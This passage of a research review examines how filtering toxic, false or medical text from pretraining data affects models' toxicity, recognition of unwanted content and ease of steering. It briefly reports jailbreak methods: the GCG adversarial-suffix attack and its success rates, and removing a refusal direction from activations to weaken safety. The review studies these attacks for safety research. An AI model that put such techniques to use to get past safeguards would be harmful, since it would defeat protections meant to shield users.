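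Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, filtered documents by the opinions they expressed instead of their tone. They wrote sentences typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American", and appended each one to the opening of every document. A language model then calculated how probable the sentence was as a continuation. If it was probable enough, they deleted the document, assuming it expressed similar views. This removed 3.7% of the corpus.

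Ngo and colleagues applied this filter after a blocklist and trained models with 355 million parameters. The maximum toxicity score was 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with the blocklist alone and 0.78 with both. On LAMBADA, the unfiltered model scored 68.0%, the blocklist model 62.2% and the model with both filters 67.5%. Deleting more text unexpectedly restored five points, perhaps partly because of chance differences between training runs. Using the second filter from the start was largely unnecessary for reducing toxicity. When they trained the blocklist model further on text that passed both filters, its maximum toxicity score fell to 0.80.

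Ngo and colleagues' method is closer to a falsehood filter than a toxicity classifier is, because it responds to the claims a document would support. A developer could use a false claim as the trigger sentence, and the researchers included misinformation in their definition of harmful text. But human readers judged only 9.4% of the removed documents harmful. Another 5.9% explained harmful views or argued against them. In a falsehood filter, the equivalent documents would be those from which the model could learn that a claim is false. The researchers measured toxicity and general language ability but not truthfulness, so their results don't show whether losing such documents would make a model less truthful.

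### The largest comparison

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to test how the age, sources and filtering of a corpus affect a model. They applied toxicity filters to the Pile, a mix of 22 sources that includes books, research papers and code, and to C4 without its usual blocklist. The filters removed documents whose Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 down to 0.3. An inverse filter removed the documents with the lowest scores instead. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models did as much training on a smaller pool of text.

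They tested toxic generation much as Welbl and colleagues had, but added prompts about gender, race and religion. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from three datasets of offensive or hateful text, then measured how reliably it ranked toxic texts above harmless ones. For question answering, they fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and tested it on about 30 other sets. The table gives the percentage change from the model trained on all of C4.

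| Toxicity filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Filtering reduced the model's generation of toxic text far more than its ability to identify it. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third, while the identification score fell by less than 2%. Identification dropped more at 0.3, mainly because of DynaHate, a dataset of examples written to fool classifiers. On DynaHate's final round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On Toxigen, which covers subtle hostility towards minorities, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Filtering the Pile at 0.3 kept about as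 much text, but reduced identification by only 2.7%.

The inverse filter gave the best toxicity identification scores on all three datasets, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to anyone building a toxicity detector. They also advise all developers to prioritize identifying toxicity over reducing toxic output during pretraining, because instruction tuning or steering can reduce toxic output later. However, they did not test these methods on their own models to see whether those that identified toxicity better were also easier to correct.

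It is hard to tell how much of a 1% or 2% difference is due to chance. The paper twice reports scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4. On Social Bias Frames, a dataset of offensive stereotypes, one score is 91.2 and the other is 93.1, although the averages over all the identification tests are nearly equal. A small gap on one dataset therefore means little. The steady decline across five thresholds is better evidence, especially as models pretrained on the Pile show a similar decline.

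Each model was fine-tuned on 10,000 batches of 128 labelled examples before the identification test, so the result shows how good a starting point the model is for a toxicity classifier. It does not show how clearly the base model already separated toxic from harmless text, and the fine-tuning may have narrowed a larger initial gap between the models.

### Quality filters raised identification

In the paper's detailed results, filtering for quality mostly improved models' ability to identify toxicity. The mildest filter, which kept 91% of C4, lowered identification by 0.1%, while stricter filters, which kept 84%, 73% and 46%, raised it by 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.8%. Toxic generation also rose, by 7% to 11%. The caption to these results states that quality filtering makes models worse at identifying toxicity, but this is evidently a mistake, since the main text also reports an improvement.

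One possible reason is that quality filters increase the share of toxic text in the data they keep. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality classifier that favours pages resembling those linked from popular Reddit posts. It removed 45% of the sentences in their sample but only 31% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the flagged share rose by about a quarter. A classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia had a similar but smaller effect. Longpre and colleagues also found that highly toxic documents tend to have above-average quality scores. Books, for example, are well edited but often contain strong language and sex.

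This can't be the whole explanation, because in Longpre and colleagues' data, high-quality and low-quality documents differed little in average toxicity, and removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation by 9.7%. Quality filtering may improve identification simply because it produces a better language model.

Of these tests, question answering comes closest to measuring truthfulness. Quality filtering raised the average question-answering score by 0.7% to 2.5%, even when it removed more than half of the corpus, while most of the toxicity filters lowered the score. But the questions mostly test knowledge, reading and common sense. Unlike TruthfulQA, none of the datasets is designed to elicit popular misconceptions, so a model could score higher on them and still repeat the misconceptions in its corpus.

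### Text by and about minority groups

In a benchmark published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to web pages and matched the names on those pages to a database of 10.8 million people. They then counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
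| Blocklist of mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality, Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

"Post-colonial" here means people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities in the West. The blocklist and the profanity classifier removed women more often than men, while the quality filter removed men more often than women. Part of the gap comes from pages that developers intend to remove, since pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The study covers only people well known enough to be in the database, so it can't show what happens to text about ordinary people or text in a minority dialect.

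The filters also flagged different text as toxic. The profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that one widely used classifier flagged. Two models trained on "toxicity-filtered" text may therefore have lost quite different material, and an experiment with Perspective does not show what another filter would do.

Welbl and colleagues found that their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Predictions also worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English more common among white Americans. The unfiltered model already predicted African-American English poorly, perhaps because only 0.07% of the documents in C4 use it.

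Filters work even less well on text that differs from the web comments most toxicity classifiers are trained on. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier on historical documents and found that it gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and too much weight to words such as "army" and "fear". In one collection of old newspapers, a word blocklisted as an insult for women always referred to a female dog or another animal.

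### Image models trained on no flagged images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators and varied the amount of unwanted training data more systematically than any of the language model experiments. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. A classifier labelled images unsafe if they showed content such as nudity, violence or self-harm. The researchers then gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 designed to elicit unsafe images, and later fine-tuned it on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers all labelled safe.

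| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering helped, but the model trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe images for a sixth of the prompts. Almost all of these came from the adversarial prompts. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the training data. Filter mistakes explain little of the remaining unsafe output, since removing every image that any of the four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The researchers think the model can combine elements of safe images into unsafe ones.

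Fine-tuning on safe images raised the rate of unsafe images for every model, and most for the cleanest of these four. The fine-tuning was meant to make the images more attractive and did not teach the models to refuse anything, so the larger increase is not clear evidence that filtered models are more fragile. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic, including the unsafe ones. The cleanest model remained the safest afterwards, though its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

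The experiment also helps distinguish the effect of the share of unwanted examples from that of their number, which Li and colleagues' toy model could not do. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million images and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. Both models were trained for equally long, so the one with the smaller collection was trained on each unsafe image more often. To check whether this repetition caused the difference, the researchers trained another model, with 0.6% unsafe images, for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The share therefore seems to matter most for unsafe output. Recognition could still depend on the number of examples, which this study did not test.

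These results apply only partly to language models, which have no separate source of knowledge like the image generator's text encoder. The generator used this encoder to interpret prompts, and other developers had already trained it on other data, so filtering the images didn't remove what it had learned. With an encoder designed to suppress unsafe content, the rate for the model trained on no flagged images fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. Most of the training images were also synthetic, and with real photographs, the rate without flagged images rose to 23.1%.

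Nudity and sexual content in the output closely tracked the amount of unsafe training data, but hate and self-harm did not. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to draw a naked body, while whether a scene is hateful depends more on context. Falsehood depends on context even more, and language models also make errors that no one wrote, so filtering out false text may be less effective at preventing it.

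### From worse identification to worse control

The argument that toxicity filtering weakens control holds only if removing toxic examples causes a model to become worse at identifying toxicity, and if this makes the model harder to correct.

In Longpre and colleagues' other experiments, the kind of text removed clearly mattered more than the amount. Removing all code and mathematics from the Pile, 19% of the text, raised toxicity identification by 0.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed the same amount lowered it by 1.6%. This counts against the simplest of several alternative explanations for the first step, that filtered models have less text to learn from.

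A narrower range of topics is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop in toxicity identification. Removing only the books, 7% of the Pile, lowered identification by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%, while a toxicity filter that removed 9% of the Pile lowered identification by 1.0%. Books are the most toxic of the Pile's sources, but they also cover many subjects and styles, and the drop in question answering suggests that losing this variety hurt the model. A toxicity filter removes much of the same kind of text, so some of its effect on identification may come from lost variety rather than the loss of toxic examples.

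Toxicity filters could also lower the identification score by removing dialects and text about minorities. The identification datasets consist largely of statements about minority groups, so a model must tell abuse from harmless mentions to score well. A model that has read little ordinary text about gay people may rate a harmless sentence about them as toxic, which lowers the score just as missing real abuse does. Separate error rates for harmless and toxic texts about each group would help distinguish these two cases, but Longpre and colleagues report only the combined score.

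A better experiment would remove an equal amount of non-toxic text for comparison. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this with very small models and a corpus in which 3.4% of the sentences were toxic. Removing the toxic sentences lowered both social bias and general performance. Removing as many non-toxic sentences lowered performance equally but reduced bias less, so the performance loss was due to the smaller corpus and the greater reduction in bias to the removal of toxic text. The study did not measure how well the models identified toxicity. A study that did should also match the comparison text to the toxic text in topic and dialect.

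Toxicity filters may also remove some of the facts that a model needs to recognise falsehoods. The strictest filter applied to C4 lowered scores by 3.8% on questions based on Wikipedia, although those questions have little to do with toxicity.

Results from Welbl and colleagues can test the second step, from identification to control. They steered their unfiltered model and their most strictly filtered one with PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity probe to guide changes to the activations. The probe was slightly worse on the filtered model, with an F1 of 0.73 instead of 0.78. If worse recognition made steering much less effective, the effect should appear in these results.

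| Prompts | Unfiltered | Unfiltered, steered | Filtered | Filtered, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmless | 44% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| Toxic | 87% | 76% | 41% | 37% |

Steering removed a similar proportion of the toxic output from both models. With harmless prompts, the reduction was 43% for the unfiltered model and 47% for the filtered one. With toxic prompts, it was 13% and 10%. After steering, the filtered model was also less toxic in every case. This is fairly good evidence that a small loss of recognition doesn't necessarily make steering less effective. It is weaker evidence about entanglement, because toxicity scores don't measure whether steering did more damage to the filtered model's other abilities.

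A separate classifier can also control toxicity without relying on the model's own ability to recognise it. Welbl and colleagues used one to check up to four continuations and return the first it classified as safe, or the least toxic if none was. With toxic prompts, this lowered the unfiltered model's toxicity rate from 87% to 31%, a lower rate than the strictest pretraining filter achieved alone. Using both lowered it to 8%.

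Other studies have found cases where filtering seems to weaken control. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which is mainly about removing dangerous knowledge, cites two of them. In both, models pretrained without toxic text and then trained for safety were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. In one, Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining and then tried to steer the models away from toxicity.

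## Adding toxic text and then steering it away

Li and colleagues added toxic text to pretraining data, whereas most filtering experiments remove it from a web corpus. They pretrained models on mixtures of web text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. They then measured how toxic each model was before and after several kinds of correction. This tests control directly, unlike most comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models.

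### Six mixtures of web text and 4chan

Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B models, which have 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a web collection that Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues had also used, and the toxic text came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the corpora grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

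Every model was trained on the same amount of C4, so a loss of clean text can't explain any difference between them. The models trained on 4chan did see more text overall, so Li and colleagues also tested versions trained on equal numbers of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%. The average on eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. Models this small have little knowledge to begin with, but adding 4chan did not noticeably make them worse.

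Adding 4chan text to the corpus made the models more toxic. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to elicit toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan in the corpus, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Without steering, toxicity kept rising until 4chan made up 20% of the corpus.

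### A small gain in recognition

To see how well the models represented toxicity internally, Li and colleagues compared a model trained with no 4chan data to one trained with 25%. They trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads using four fifths of their labelled ToxiGen texts, then tested it on the rest. The probes were more accurate on the second model, but only by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This interval reflects variation across the heads of just two models, so it doesn't account for chance differences between training runs.

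Average probe accuracy may matter less than the accuracy of the best heads, since steering changes only those. The model trained on 4chan had more heads with unusually accurate probes. Li and colleagues also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. Both lists consist mostly of unrelated word fragments, so this is weak evidence. In a more practical test, they gave the models four examples and asked whether a new text was toxic. The models' answers improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose.

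None of these tests measures entanglement. Li and colleagues measured it in their Markov-chain experiment but not in Olmo-1B, where nobody knows which other features to compare. The evidence about entanglement in Olmo-1B therefore has to come from how much damage steering does.

### Steering and prompting

Li and colleagues steered each model away from toxicity at three strengths. Increasing the share of 4chan text in the pretraining corpus, up to 10%, made the steered models' output less toxic. Beyond 10%, steered toxicity on ToxiGen rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. They also tried simply instructing the models to produce respectful, unbiased output.

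The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means the correction did more harm to general ability.

| Pretraining | Correction | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
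| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03, but lowered the ToxiGen score by 5 points in the clean model and by 33 points in the one trained on 4chan. The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before steering and far less toxic afterward. It also scored lower on ToxiGen than models trained with two earlier methods that label the pretraining text with its toxicity.

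Prompting also worked better on the model trained on 4chan, even though it doesn't use a toxicity direction. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction left the clean model's score almost unchanged but cut the 4chan-trained model's score by nearly half. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the details of one steering method.

Medium and strong steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan. Medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, against 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, against 0.28. If toxicity were less entangled with other features in the 4chan model, an equal push should do less damage. But the same nominal strength may push the two models by different amounts, and steering also had a larger effect on toxicity in the 4chan model. A fair test has to compare the effect on toxicity at strengths that do equal damage to both models.

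### Comparing the models at equal loss

In the table, the clean model with strong steering and the model trained on 4chan with medium steering have nearly the same loss (2.88 and 2.85). The model trained on 4chan is much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14.3 against 13.3.

The clean model has slightly higher loss in that comparison, which gives it a slight advantage on toxicity. Linear interpolation between its results at different steering strengths gives an estimate of its toxicity at the other model's exact loss.

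| Loss | ToxiGen, clean (estimated) | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean (estimated) | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

The advantage is large at both levels on ToxiGen. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it is about 4 points for light corrections and almost zero at a loss of 2.85. The table does not show which model would do better beyond that loss, because Li and colleagues did not steer the clean model as far.

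The difference between the two benchmarks may come from the probes, which were trained on ToxiGen texts. If the steering directions came from the same probes, the ToxiGen test used the same kind of text as the researchers used to find the directions. Real Toxicity Prompts would then be the better guide to how steering works on unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues also picked the 10% mixture because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, so chance probably makes that result look slightly better than it is.

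A model with a loss of 3.23 is also badly damaged. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.61 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 46% lower on average. Perspective rates only toxicity, so incoherent text can get an excellent score. Li and colleagues did not report MMLU or other benchmark results for the steered models, so the loss is the only evidence of how much ability they kept.

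### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Developers rarely rely on steering alone, so Li and colleagues also gave models two standard kinds of post-training. They used supervised fine-tuning on general instruction, mathematics and code datasets, and preference optimisation on a general dataset of ranked answers. They did not design either kind of training specifically to remove toxicity.

| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: Real Toxicity Prompts | Preference optimisation: ToxiGen | Preference optimisation: Real Toxicity Prompts |
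|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the amount of 4chan data in pretraining made little difference to toxicity. The clean model scored 39.3 on ToxiGen, and the model trained on 10% 4chan scored 37.6. The second model had been 8 points more toxic before fine-tuning, so general instruction data was enough to remove the whole disadvantage.

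Preference optimisation gave a much bigger difference. It hardly helped the clean model but brought the one trained on 10% 4chan down to 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on Real Toxicity Prompts, with a loss of 2.73, against 2.71 for the clean model. The Real Toxicity Prompts score is about as good as that of the clean model under strong steering, with a much smaller increase in loss, and is the best evidence in the paper that the benefit extends beyond ToxiGen. Preference optimisation may help the 4chan-trained model more because it trains on contrasts between better and worse answers, and a model that already separates hostile from civil text can learn that difference more easily. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they report no error bars for these results.

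They also tried GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes it comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the one trained on 4chan. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. This gap between the models is weak evidence that toxic pretraining protects against attacks. It amounts to 15 requests, and if the results were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Strong steering also damages the model trained on 4chan more than the clean one, which might by itself make it worse at carrying out harmful requests.

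### Limits of the design

The experiment tests the effect of adding a lot of toxic text to a corpus, which is not quite the same as the effect of not filtering. The smallest amount of 4chan text added was 5%, more than the toxic share that Mendu and colleagues estimated for ordinary web corpora, and it came on top of whatever toxic text C4 already contained. Most developers face a choice between a web corpus with its natural amount of toxicity and the same corpus with less, and no pair of models in the experiment matches that choice.

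In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, steering worked about equally well on the filtered and unfiltered models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, weak steering reduced toxicity on ToxiGen by 12% in the clean model but by 67% in the model trained with added toxic text. The two studies are hard to compare because they used different steering methods and toxicity measures. But their results are compatible if raising toxic text well above its natural level improves steering, while filtering it below that level makes little difference. In that case, Li and colleagues' results would show that extra toxic text can be useful, but would not be a strong reason to stop filtering. Their claim to have given a "definitive answer" on whether to filter goes too far.

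4chan is also an extreme source. Its posts have their own slang, format and topics, so the model could learn to distinguish 4chan from the rest of the web instead of learning toxicity in general. Steering away from toxicity would then partly mean steering away from 4chan. That might also explain why a polite instruction worked so well, since it strongly suggests that the text isn't from 4chan. Toxic text scattered across ordinary websites might not produce a direction as easy to find.

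Li and colleagues' steering tests lack an obvious control, which is a model trained with the same amount of added text from a civil forum instead of 4chan. Without it, the improvement in steering might come from informal conversation rather than toxicity. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* included a comparable control. The larger amount of text alone is a less likely explanation, because the model trained on 10% 4chan predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the clean model did.

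The toxicity scores are another weakness, because automatic classifiers are biased against text with identity terms. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a paper on another steering method, also warns of this bias. It matters more on ToxiGen than on most benchmarks. A steered model could lower its score by no longer mentioning gay or Jewish people, without becoming any less hostile. Human ratings of a few hundred continuations would help show whether this happened.

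Even if the main result is right, a direction that makes toxicity easy to remove may also make it easy to restore, and Li and colleagues only steered away from toxicity. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a related problem in models whose pretraining data included moral reflections. These models resisted harmful requests better than ordinary ones, but lost more of their resistance when the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations. This may be because good training gives a model a sharper representation of harmful behaviour, which an attacker can exploit. For a model with public weights, that risk could outweigh the benefit.

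### How frequency affects the representation of facts

Li and colleagues present their work as extending Merullo and colleagues' finding that the frequency of facts is linked to their linear representation. The earlier evidence comes from ordinary pretraining runs, so it does not depend on an unusual source such as 4chan.

The success of edits to the model's answer correlated most strongly with how often a fact's subject and answer appeared together in the training data. That correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for how often the answer did. A second model could also use measurements of the language model's linear structure to estimate how often an answer occurred in the training data. On relations it had not seen, its estimates were right to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based only on the probability the language model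 gave to the answer were hardly better than guessing the average.

The smallest model in Merullo and colleagues' study needed about 4,000 joint appearances per fact before a direction appeared. If toxicity followed the same rule, Li and colleagues' clean model should already have had a usable direction for it, since the model would have read 200 million toxic tokens if only 1% of the C4 text were toxic. Strong steering cut the clean model's ToxiGen score by more than half, so it did have a usable direction. The 4chan posts must therefore have improved an existing direction, and a threshold for when a direction first appears does not predict how much further text will improve it.

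Merullo and colleagues counted every training sequence in which both names appeared, whatever it said about them, so a page denying that Paris is the capital of France counted as much as one asserting it. Their linear maps show that a model connects France with Paris in a simple way, but not that it has a direction separating true statements from false ones. The result does suggest that removing accurate text about rare subjects could make those facts harder to edit or steer.

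### Evidence from larger models

Li and colleagues' models were small and trained on little text. The earliest OLMo checkpoints that Merullo and colleagues examined had been trained on 41 billion tokens, more than any model in the 4chan experiment. Larger studies have tested related ideas, but each differs from that experiment in important ways.

The closest support comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them instruction and safety training, then fine-tuned them on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with a model pretrained on the raw corpus and 43.8% with one pretrained only on documents rated completely safe. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe documents to the safe ones lowered the rate to 33.6%.

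This result is in the same direction as Li and colleagues', but the strict filter also removed documents with only slight safety concerns, so the model lost much harmless discussion of difficult subjects. The test measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language, and the researchers did not steer the models. *Deep Ignorance* ran further attacks on models from this study. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and they were vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. These findings weaken the case for filtering as a safeguard, but they aren't evidence that toxic text makes control easier.

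*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used models of the same size, trained on 600 billion tokens of text. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. The other models' training data included rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals, introduced at various points in pretraining, but no raw toxic text. Their advantage could therefore come from learning to refuse rather than from exposure to toxic text.

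*IF-GUIDE* (2025), by contrast, describes a method that finds the toxic tokens contributing most to a model's toxicity and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with ordinary models, and by up to three times compared with standard correction methods, including preference optimisation. The resulting models could still be harder to steer, but they need less steering if their output is much less toxic from the start.

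Post-training may also erase the effect of filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out discussion of AI systems, including misaligned ones, and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. Text about AI differs from abusive text, however, and these models also received extra text showing AI systems behaving well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that small models with medical content filtered out of their training data were worse at recognising such content, but that this gap closed as models grew. Models can recognise medical text partly because its terms are unfamiliar. Toxic text consists mostly of words that models have also seen in harmless contexts, so recognition of toxicity may not recover in the same way.

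The effect of a pretraining method can also grow with scale. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserting moral reflections from the start of training made models less likely to choose a risky option in moral dilemmas. The improvement over ordinary pretraining was about 2 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and 18 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. An experiment with 20 billion tokens is therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect in a large model, where it could be larger or smaller. The most useful replication would repeat the 4chan mixtures at two or three larger sizes, with a civil forum as the control.

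### What would have to hold for falsehood

Li and colleagues mention dishonest content among the things developers filter out, but they leave the question of whether their result extends beyond toxicity to future work. The equivalent claim for falsehood would be that training a model on more false text makes it easier to steer towards the truth. For that to be true, several conditions would have to hold, and some of them look doubtful.

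One is that a shortage of false text currently limits how well people can steer models. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, one false example in a thousand was enough for a truth direction to form. If real models behave similarly, their web training data already contains more than enough false text to form one. Extra false text might still improve the direction, as adding 4chan text apparently did for toxicity.

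The false text would also need something in common that the model can detect. Hostile posts about different groups share a tone and much of their vocabulary, but a wrong date for a battle and a wrong dose for a medicine share neither. Joshi and colleagues found that truth generalised across topics only when some sources were reliable throughout, so the best counterpart to 4chan might be a collection of conspiracy sites. Adding text from these sites could give a model a clear direction for conspiratorial writing. Steering away from that direction would probably reduce conspiracy theories but do little about errors in sober, well-written text.

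A more basic difference is that almost any civil continuation corrects toxicity, but only the true answer corrects a false one, and the model must have learned that answer to give it. Steering away from "Sydney" as the capital of Australia doesn't help if the model then answers "Melbourne". False text can also change what a model learns as fact, whereas toxic text mostly affects how it writes. Adding false statements might therefore sharpen the truth direction while weakening the knowledge that steering relies on.

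*Deep Ignorance* draws a similar distinction to explain why filtering worked well against dangerous biological knowledge but poorly against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. It suggests that a model may need bad examples to control a propensity, such as rudeness, which requires no precise knowledge. Precise facts, by contrast, come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning the facts. The researchers formed this hypothesis after seeing the results and did not set out to test it.

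Truthfulness seems to involve both propensity and knowledge. Exposure to false text might help with a model's propensity to say what it knows, instead of what a questioner wants to hear or what a conspiracy site would say. False text is more likely to do harm when the model has to learn the right answer in the first place. A fair test would therefore keep the reliable text constant, add false statements about some subjects and not others, and compare the result with adding the same amount of true text. It would need to count true answers after steering, because a model that learns to say "I don't know" would make fewer false statements without becoming more informative.

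## Removing a whole subject and testing recognition and refusal

A toxicity filter removes a tone but leaves in most of the subjects that toxic text covers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, instead describes models pretrained without a whole subject, medicine. These models could still tell medical text from other text, and one version learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on everything. This is the main evidence against the idea that a model must read unwanted text before anyone can control how it responds to it. Whether the result applies to falsehood depends on whether a model can tell false statements from true ones as easily as it can tell medicine from other subjects.

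### Three ways to remove medical text

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small learn little of the real thing. They aimed to remove the models' clinical knowledge, such as symptoms and treatments, but keep their knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

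They compared three filters. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. The other two work on single tokens. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's input but ignores its predictions of them during training, so the model isn't trained to produce them. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token isn't in the input either. If a travel blogger mentions taking ibuprofen for a migraine, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole page. Loss masking leaves "ibuprofen" and "migraine" in the input without training the model to produce them, and token removal hides both words.

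Medical text was widely scattered, and about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Models can also learn from scattered text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

### What the filtered models lost

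All the filters worked, and token removal worked best. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores on subjects far from medicine did not noticeably change, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the document filtering on models with up to a billion parameters and found that the loss on biology questions rose a quarter to a third as much as the loss on medical ones.

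Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models to chat and gave them common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and document filtering had a smaller effect. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, and others were fluent but false. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs at temperatures below 40°F and Covid at temperatures below 70°F. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

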